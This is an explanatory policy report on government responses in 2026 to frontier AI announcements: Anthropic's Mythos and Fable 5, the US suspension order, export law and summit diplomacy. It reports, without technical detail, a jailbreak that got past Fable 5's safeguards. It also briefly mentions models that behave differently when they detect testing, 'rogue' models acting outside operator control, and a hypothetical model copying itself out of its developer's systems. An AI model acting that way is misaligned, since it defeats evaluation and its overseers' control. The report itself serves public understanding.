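# How governments might coordinate after a major frontier AI announcement

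## What is a major model announcement, and why does it call for more than one government?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. "General-purpose" means that one system can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a contract, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. Last year's frontier model is usually an ordinary product today. The US think tank Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, puts the American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft are also building frontier models, as are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

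A major model announcement is a company's disclosure of a new model whose abilities lead governments to consider urgent action, whether or not the company releases it. Governments mostly ignore the many other models that companies release. The leading example of a major announcement is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with such strong cybersecurity skills that it could also make hacking much easier. Within about two months, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models. The Center for American Progress traces the order directly to Mythos.

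The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* sorts the risks from such a model into misuse (someone uses the model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon), malfunction (the model behaves in harmful ways its makers did not intend, up to escaping their control) and systemic risks such as mass job losses. An emergency meeting of leaders would most likely concern misuse or malfunction, because mass job losses would develop more slowly.

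### Jailbreaks, tests and institutes

Developers build safeguards into their models to make them refuse tasks such as planning a cyberattack. A jailbreak is a way to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and it can be as simple as a cleverly worded request. A government therefore has to ask both what a model can do and how much of that a stranger with an account could get it to do. A company may believe its safeguards work when a government doesn't. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, such a disagreement led to Washington's order to Anthropic in June.

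In pre-release testing, a government body examines a model before the public can use it. This body is usually an AI security institute, which some countries call a "safety institute". Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department.

The main difficulty is getting access to the model. The American scheme, under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, is voluntary. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for a government access period of up to 30 days. In the European Union, the AI Act gives the AI Office legal power to demand information from developers and run its own evaluations, although RUSI observes that developers are reluctant to open up to a body that also regulates them.

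A clean test result is also weaker evidence than it seems. According to the summary of the safety report's findings in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit. So even a government with full access and a month for testing would have to make a judgement, and another government might reasonably reach a different one.

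### Three events that need different responses

Suppose a company reports a dangerous ability in a model that it has not released. The model has harmed nobody yet, and the company still controls every copy, assuming nobody has stolen one. Governments have to work out who gets access, in what order, and whether defenders can repair their software before attackers obtain something comparable. This was the situation with Mythos in April. Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, which lets people who defend computer systems use the model to find and fix weaknesses. Governments have some time to think in a case like this, but nobody can say how much, because it depends on how quickly rivals progress.

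The problem is worse when a model proves unsafe after release, because people already depend on it. Anthropic launched Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use, on 9 June. Three days later the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not easily separate its customers by nationality, so it cut off everyone. A government in this position weighs the danger of leaving the model available against the damage from withdrawing it, and much of that damage may occur in other countries.

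A developer can withdraw a model only if it runs on the developer's own servers. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model even if a government orders them to stop. If an open-weight model turns out to be unsafe, the only useful measures left are defenses against the harm it could do.

An announcement may also concern a model that has already caused harm. RUSI, relying on Anthropic's account, describes a case from late 2025 in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. By late summer 2026, the Center for American Progress was describing numerous disclosed hacking incidents involving "rogue" models, which act outside their operators' control. Responding to such incidents looks more like handling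 any other cyber emergency. Governments need to stop the attack, warn others who have the same weakness, and establish who or what was responsible. The government with the most at stake is the one whose hospitals or banks are down, and it may have no frontier developer in its country.

Real events will be harder to classify. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but then fails to improve itself further. Governments could treat this as an unsafe model or as a harm in progress. One might send its technology minister to the meeting and another its defence minister, and the two would arrive with different ideas of its purpose.

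### Why one government is not enough

There is a decent case that the US government alone is enough. The leading developers are American companies. In June the US government took two models offline worldwide with a single letter. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. The public got it on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

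That case covers very little beyond the withdrawal of an American product. A Commerce Department letter does not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot, and it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. It also does not repair vulnerable software. If a model can find a flaw in a widely used program, somebody has to install the fix in Lyon and Osaka as well as in Chicago.

People outside the United States have no say in the decision but still bear its effects. The company, the data centres that run its model, the users and the possible victims can easily be in four different countries. RUSI took the June episode as proof that allies can lose access to a frontier model overnight if the US government wishes. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) quotes Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, as saying that countries in this situation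 "can be put in an extremely vulnerable position". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that his country needed to "build out and diversify". That may be right, but it takes years and so would not help in the week of an announcement.

Information is distributed even more unevenly than authority. The company has trained the model, run it for weeks and read the internal test results. A testing institute sees what the company shows it, and other governments see what the institute's government chooses to pass on. The United States may not pass on much, because the threshold for which models fall under the June order is classified, and the administration reportedly completed its framework for developers in early August without publishing it. An ally therefore cannot check whether a given model should have triggered an American review, let alone what the reviewers found.

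The decision may also be due within days. The American scheme sets a 30-day period, but Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when Lutnick's order came. G7 leaders met five days after the order only because their annual summit happened to fall that week.

Mengesha argues that nobody has authority over all the areas an AI emergency would touch, and that the critical conversations would be happening for the first time or between parties who don't know how the others reason. He also cites climate experiments in which players contribute to a common fund to avert a catastrophe. When players don't know where the threshold for catastrophe lies, contributions collapse, even among those who understand the stakes and want to cooperate. Governments that cannot tell how dangerous a new model is are in much the same position, and each has a reason to wait for the others. The argument is only suggestive,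 because it rests on analogies with nuclear safety, pandemics and critical infrastructure, but what happened in June fits it rather well.

On 9 November, signatories of a declaration in Paris agreed that frontier models cross national borders and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, according to Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The first governments to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed. Governments that plainly cannot manage the risks alone can agree to this more easily, and the ones that most need persuading, the United States, Britain and China, were not on that first list.

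### The G7, the G20 and the Security Council

The Group of Seven (G7) consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. Each year one member holds the presidency, which means it calls the meetings, drafts the statements and can invite guests. France invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya, Qatar, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates to the June 2026 summit at Evian, according to Associated Press' *The Latest* (2026). China did not attend as a member or a guest.

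The G20 includes China, all seven G7 countries, Argentina, Australia, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey, the European Union and the African Union. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, has promised to make the control of AI central to the group's discussions.

The G7 and G20 issue political statements but cannot make law. A government that ignores a statement risks embarrassment. Measures that need legal force, such as a ban on a model or a duty to report incidents, have to come from national ministries and parliaments, or from the EU.

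The UN Security Council differs in that the UN Charter requires all member states to carry out its decisions. Five of its fifteen members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. But any permanent member can veto a substantive resolution, and the two countries with the most important frontier developers are permanent members. Given what Kratsios told the council in September, a binding resolution on frontier models looks out of reach for now.

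Public reporting to mid-November 2026 shows no summit called solely because of a model announcement, though several meetings came close. At Evian, the wars in Iran and Ukraine took up most of the three days, and leaders discussed AI over a working lunch on the last day. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that the lunch produced nothing binding. RUSI maintains that the leaders did not discuss the order against Anthropic, but this is hard to verify because the event was held behind closed doors.

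The Paris talks of 9 November were part of an existing event, Global Tech Thinkers, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). The EU leaders' meeting in Dublin four days later, which followed a run of incidents with rogue AI agents, was perhaps the closest thing to a crisis summit. But according to Dunya News' *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit* (2026), the invitation referred to the rapid pace of AI in general, the agenda included how Europe could catch up with America and China, and Ukraine became a second major topic.

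### Main events of 2026, April to mid-November

- April: Anthropic announces Mythos.
- 2 June: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary government review of some frontier models before release.
- 9 June: Anthropic launches Fable 5 for general use.
- 12 June: The US Commerce Department orders Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspends access for all customers.
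- 17 June: G7 leaders meet AI executives at Evian; iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* mentions talks on a "trusted partners" scheme.
- 26 June: OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to a limited group at the US government's request.
- 9 July: OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public.
- By 21 July: Washington has lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, according to Hiscott and colleagues.
- Late July: Staff of AI companies petition the US government to help slow the industry down, the subject of Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026).
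- Early August: The Trump administration reportedly completes its voluntary framework for developers and keeps it secret.
- 14 September: The United Nations calls for urgent action, days after an Anthropic researcher's public resignation, in AFP's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026).
- 22 September: The Dutch government publishes a call by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing, reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.
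- 23 September: The Security Council, at a meeting that France convened, hears the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI ask for international safeguards.
- 20 October: G7 digital ministers meet online and their chair issues a statement on AI security, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.
- 9 November: About 50 participants join President Macron's AI talks in Paris and online, by the count in Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026), and six governments sign the Paris Call.
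- 13 November: EU leaders hold their first summit on AI, in Dublin.

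## What did governments do when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026?

Before announcing Mythos, Anthropic briefed senior US officials on how the model could help both attackers and defenders, a company official confirmed to The Hill. About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two cybersecurity companies about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. Reuters reported this in *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), citing CNBC. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports that a White House briefing on Mythos worried Vance, who had championed AI deregulation, and that he told the executives, "We all need to work together on this."

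### What Anthropic announced on 7 April

The model's full name is Claude Mythos Preview. (Mythos 5, one of the two models in the June order, came later.) According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks it found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It did nearly all of this without human steering.

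Anthropic gave three examples. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. In the third, the model combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The maintainers had already fixed all of these. For many of the others, Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that would let it prove later what it had known, so in April outsiders had to take most of the claim on trust.

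Anthropic did not plan to put the model on general sale. It expected the same abilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no interest in using them safely, and it wanted the maintainers of important software to fix it first. It also lacked safeguards good enough to block the model's most dangerous outputs, and intended to test new ones on a weaker model.

Anthropic gave eleven outside partners access to the model through Project Glasswing: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million of free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. All eleven named partners are American, and JPMorgan is the only bank. No government was on the list,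 though Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the US Treasury and other agencies were soon asking to join.

### The bank chiefs at the Treasury

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury building. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) lists Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not come. The meeting came together quickly partly by luck. According to OODA Loop's summary of CNBC's reporting, the bankers were in Washington for a board meeting of their lobby group, the Financial Services Forum, and received the invitation around a dinner early in the week.

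Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar future models, and were taking precautions. The published accounts mention no deadline or order. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's attendance showed the concern was about the financial system and unrelated to the administration's legal fight with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, and an appeals court declined to suspend the label the same week as the meeting.

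The meeting stayed private for two days, until Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, confirmed it on Fox News. He added that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision, though it mentioned discussions with officials. The two accounts are compatible, but only Hassett described the government as a party to the decision.

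### Regulators in other countries

Canada followed within three days, when the Bank of Canada discussed Mythos with the country's major banks and the finance department on Friday 10 April. They met in the Bank's financial sector resiliency group (membership described in CFJC Today, 2026). A week later the Bank's governor, Tiff Macklem, said that nobody yet knew the full implications. The finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called Mythos a "test case" for how governments react to new technology, according to *Anthropic's Mythos shows need to 'come to grips' with AI risks* (Lord, 2026).

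Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, spoke on 14 April of waking up to find that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world" open. He thought this had been "last Friday", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). If he meant this literally, he learned of the problem three days after Wall Street did. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic's Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported that the Bank had put Mythos on the agenda of its Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, where financial firms meet the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the National Cyber Security Centre. The group met on 22 April and declared the sector "prepared".

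That confidence weakened. On 15 May the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury said in a joint statement that current frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do, at greater speed and lower cost, and that firms which had underinvested in basic security would become increasingly exposed. They told boards to learn enough about the risk to set strategy, and told firms to fix more flaws and fix them faster, including flaws in suppliers' software. They said these expectations were not new.

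Authorities in Asia and Australia responded in the same weeks. South Korea's financial regulators held emergency meetings in mid-April, mostly to understand what was happening. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published a warning on 15 April that did not name Mythos, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore urged banks to find and fix their weaknesses. Australia's securities regulator said it expected firms to be "on the front foot every day", according to The Star's *Asia regulators raise scrutiny on banks amid Mythos AI fears* (2026).

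India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met bank chiefs and central bank officials on 23 April (Surabhi, 2026, *Mythos impact*). She called the threat unprecedented. According to the official account, News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026), banks were asked to report suspicious activity to the national cyber emergency team immediately, share intelligence with it in real time, and have their association build a joint response mechanism.

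Japan went furthest in setting up a new group. On 24 April the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, brought together the central bank governor, the three largest banks, the Tokyo Stock Exchange and the National Cybersecurity Office, and proposed what she called a Japanese version of Project Glasswing for finance. The name overstated the group's role, since it was at first a place to share information, while Glasswing's members had access to the model. Okasaka reported for Reuters that the group first met on 14 May with 36 members, including the Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI.

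The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, took longer to act in public. Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of its supervisory board, called Mythos a "game-changer" on 13 May in the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint* (2026). He was especially worried about patches. When a software company publishes a fix, an attacker can study it to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not installed it. This used to take weeks, but with Mythos it could take hours or less. Banks that had left minor flaws for a later maintenance cycle now had to fix them urgently. The ECB called banks to a meeting on Tuesday 26 May, seven weeks after the one in Washington, to stress this urgency, according to Bloomberg's *ECB Convenes Banks to Fix Flaws Exposed by AI Models, FT Says* (2026).

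### Why bank supervisors moved first

Mythos was a problem for anyone who depends on software, and Anthropic's announcement mentioned medical records and power grids as well as banks. But finance ministries and central banks already had forums where they could discuss it. The British and Canadian groups included the right people, so officials only had to email them and add Mythos to the agenda.

Bessent and Powell also knew which banks to invite. Regulators keep a list of banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system, and every bank the two summoned was on it. A health minister who wanted to call a similar meeting would first have to decide which hospitals to include.

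Bank supervisors did not need a new law to ask a bank how quickly it installs patches, and banks have to answer. In Britain, the authorities could point to existing rules on operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep working through a disruption. In the euro area, Elderson could point to the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. Regulators have also required banks to hold some capital against losses from events such as cyberattacks.

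Katayama also argued on 24 April that the state has to protect the financial system in a way that it does not have to protect a logistics company (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance*, 2026). She said an attack on a manufacturer can be serious for that company, but banks are connected to one another and settle payments in real time, so an attack on one can quickly become a market problem or a loss of confidence in all of them.

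These powers apply only to banks. A supervisor can tell a bank to install a patch but cannot make a software company write one, and has no say over who may use the model. When a reporter asked Katayama whether Japan would restrict such systems, she said it was unclear whether anyone could, since future ones might be as freely available as Linux. She thought American and European authorities had not reached a conclusion either.

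### The White House argues about reviewing models

Discussion in Washington soon shifted from banks to models. On 17 April Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' sources said the government was in litigation with Anthropic even though nearly every department wanted its product. One official complained that Anthropic was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government", but conceded that it was working.

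By the end of April the White House was trying to influence who else got the model. Anthropic wanted to admit about 70 more organisations, for a total of roughly 120, and the administration told the company that it objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials cited security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The company did not go ahead until 2 June, when it announced about 150 new members after what Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes as several weeks of work with the US government and others. Nobody has pointed to a legal order behind the delay, so the White House's objection seems to have been enough to cause it.

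Meanwhile officials were debating whether the government should see every powerful model before the public did. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), economic and technology advisers feared anything that would complicate the release of American products, while the national security side feared a major cyberattack that used AI. The proposals kept changing. One would have had the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments used them, and another was a formal review of all new models. A milder version would have given the government first access without the power to block a release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The next day Hassett said that the White House was studying a process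 in which developers would release models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA [Food and Drug Administration] drug" (Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)).

The draft that the White House showed companies on 19 May asked developers to submit certain models at least 90 days before release, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Trump was due to sign the order two days later at a ceremony with technology executives, but he called it off hours beforehand. He had spoken to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as the White House's AI adviser in March. Musk denied influencing the decision. "I didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead", Trump said, referring to the lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quoted a source as saying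 the order was "just something doomers wanted", meaning people who expect AI to end in disaster.

OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor, and Anthropic had also indicated that it favoured voluntary vetting, so the opponents did not speak for the whole industry. Views also differed within White House offices. Semafor reported that officials at the National Economic Council and members of Vice President Vance's staff were receptive to the opponents' case, even though Hassett, who runs the council, had been comparing models to medicines two weeks earlier and Vance had been among the first to be alarmed.

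Some objections were about details. Industry sources asked why the Treasury would lead on finding and fixing flaws in models, which the government's cybersecurity and standards agencies normally do. They also asked whether a developer that had given Washington a model 90 days early could still share it with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests. The period had been cut from 90 days to 30 by the time Trump signed Executive Order 14409, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony.

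### Was the alarm exaggerated?

Some industry experts suspected a marketing ploy from the start. That was reasonable, because Anthropic was saying its product was too powerful to sell at a time when it needed political support in Washington. A Trump adviser told Axios that one purpose of the 17 April meeting was to find out how much of the story was nonsense. Yet Sacks, who had long accused the company of scaring people for advantage, placed the cyber risk "more on the real side". He reasoned that a model that gets better at writing code will get better at finding bugs, and then at combining them into an attack (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). Although he took the risk seriously, he helped to stop the order on government review a month later.

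Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark played down Mythos for a different reason, saying it was not a "special model". He expected other companies to match it within months, and Chinese open-weight models to do so within a year to a year and a half after that. The first prediction came true almost at once, with Axios describing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as Mythos's equal by early May. That supports the regulators who had warned about "similar models", and it weakens the case that restricting one company's product would buy much time.

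Later figures support the claim about finding flaws. On 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The number is Anthropic's own, but Britain's AISI had also tested the model and found it a "step up" on earlier ones. Repairs were much slower. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that maintainers had fixed only 97 of the 1,596 flaws the project had disclosed to them, about 6 per cent, so later models could still find the rest.

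The feared attack on the banks had not happened by mid-June. The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* reported that nobody was publicly known to have used Mythos against a European institution. This supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because Anthropic had kept the model from most would-be attackers and banks had spent two months tightening their defences. However, Anthropic had acknowledged unauthorised access to the model by 23 April, according to News Arena India. On balance, the April warnings described the model's abilities accurately, but those who expected an early disaster were wrong, at least about the timing.

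### Did countries act together?

Finance officials talked to one another about Mythos. Many of them were in Washington for the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings the week after the announcement, and Macklem said that Mythos came up a lot on the sidelines. Katayama said on 22 April that she had heard strong concerns from the Greek finance minister, who chairs the Eurogroup of euro area finance ministers, according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript. Bessent met her in Tokyo on 12 May, and her working group was to draw on information from the US government. Mythos was also a matter for the G7's finance ministers.

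But each national authority called in its own banks and made its own assessment and decisions, and the assessments did not agree. On 22 April the British group said it was prepared, and the next day Sitharaman called the threat unprecedented. British banks may have been better prepared than Indian ones, but it is at least as likely that the two sides had seen different information, because hardly any of the banks had been able to try the model.

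Acting separately made some sense. Banks install their own patches, and a supervisor in Mumbai has no power over a bank in Toronto. The instructions were also similar (find flaws, fix them faster, report incidents), so a joint communiqué might have added little. Anthropic and its partners, rather than governments, coordinated some of the work on flaws in widely used software by reporting them privately to the maintainers.

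Access to Mythos in other countries depended on a decision by the United States. Japan's three largest banks were due to get the model by mid-May, according to Regulation Asia (2026). Euro area banks did not have it, Elderson said that same week, although the European Commission had been in talks with Anthropic about its models for at least a month. Foreign governments could ask Anthropic for access, but by then the company was negotiating with the White House over who would get it. When the ECB gathered its banks at the end of May, it invited an American bank that had been testing Mythos to share its findings, CPO Magazine reported.

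## What happened when Washington cut off access to a released model in June 2026?

By early June, US security officials no longer trusted Anthropic to decide who could use Mythos. The administration had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites The Washington Post for this account. It adds that a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when officials asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

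### From the release to the shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too.

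In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, US officials, Britain's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and that nobody objected.

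Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a narrower way past the safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Bessent at the Treasury. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but also stressed, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources, that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all developers' frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

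Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the fullest timeline of Friday 12 June. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. Washington time they phoned and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat", which they did not describe. Both models were still online when the 90 minutes ran out. Lutnick's letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

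Officials set the 90-minute deadline during the earlier phone call, when they had not yet cited any legal power for their demand. Lutnick's letter took effect immediately, although some later accounts say it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so Americans lost access too. The company's older models stayed available.

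### How the government let the models back

Talks began at once. Dawn reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, joined a meeting with Anthropic's technical staff at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. The two sides had reached an impasse by Tuesday, and the models were still offline when the G7 leaders met on Wednesday.

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees access to Mythos 5, but he left the controls on Fable 5 in place (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The organisations on the list were American. He withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

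In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise Amazon's technique. The company reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but interrupts ordinary programming work more often. CAISI examined the safeguards. Lutnick's public explanation was that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

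The withdrawal came with conditions. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by two lawyers who had represented a customer suing over the order, lists three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

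### Was the jailbreak serious enough?

Lutnick gave no reasons in his first letter, so the government's case must be pieced together from officials' later statements. David Sacks gave the fullest account, saying that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic refused to fix it or pull the model. Others complained about the company's attitude. A senior official spoke of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and several sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the 2 June executive order.

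Anthropic denies refusing to fix anything. It said the jailbreak was narrow, leading Fable 5 to point out some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use one. When the company ran the same tests on other models, many weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, could write the demonstration code. If that is right, foreigners cut off from Fable 5 could still get the same capabilities elsewhere.

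Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outsiders mostly agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked the questions ordinary defenders ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross within two days. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the department that issued the order, so its praise for the old safeguards would be awkward for Lutnick.

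The better argument for the government is that only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, and if one team got a little way past them within two days, another might get further. This argument doesn't depend on what Amazon extracted. An administration official told Axios that rival models were not threats in the same way because they did not pass the bar Mythos had set. EFF, a digital-rights group, disputes this and maintains that other models with similar hacking abilities faced no controls.

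Export lawyer Dilyn Loveless finds the government's case persuasive. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless describes a fast, sweeping suspension as the conservative choice, because officials can stop the exports first and settle the technical facts later. That is a reasonable defence of imposing the suspension on Friday night, but a much weaker defence of keeping it in place for eighteen days, given that Anthropic's engineers were meeting officials almost daily and the report was only days old when the talks began.

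Some people suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as vindication of the Pentagon's separate fight with the company. A federal judge later ruled the Pentagon's measures in that fight illegal (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The White House insisted that the two disputes were unrelated. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When members pressed him on whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

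### How export law reached a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods. Usually BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters look up whether they need a licence for a particular destination.

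No such control applied to Fable 5. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one exporter that a named item now needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. BIS had sent these letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but those concerned particular buyers. A letter covering every foreigner was new. Kessler confirmed that no interagency review took place and said these letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

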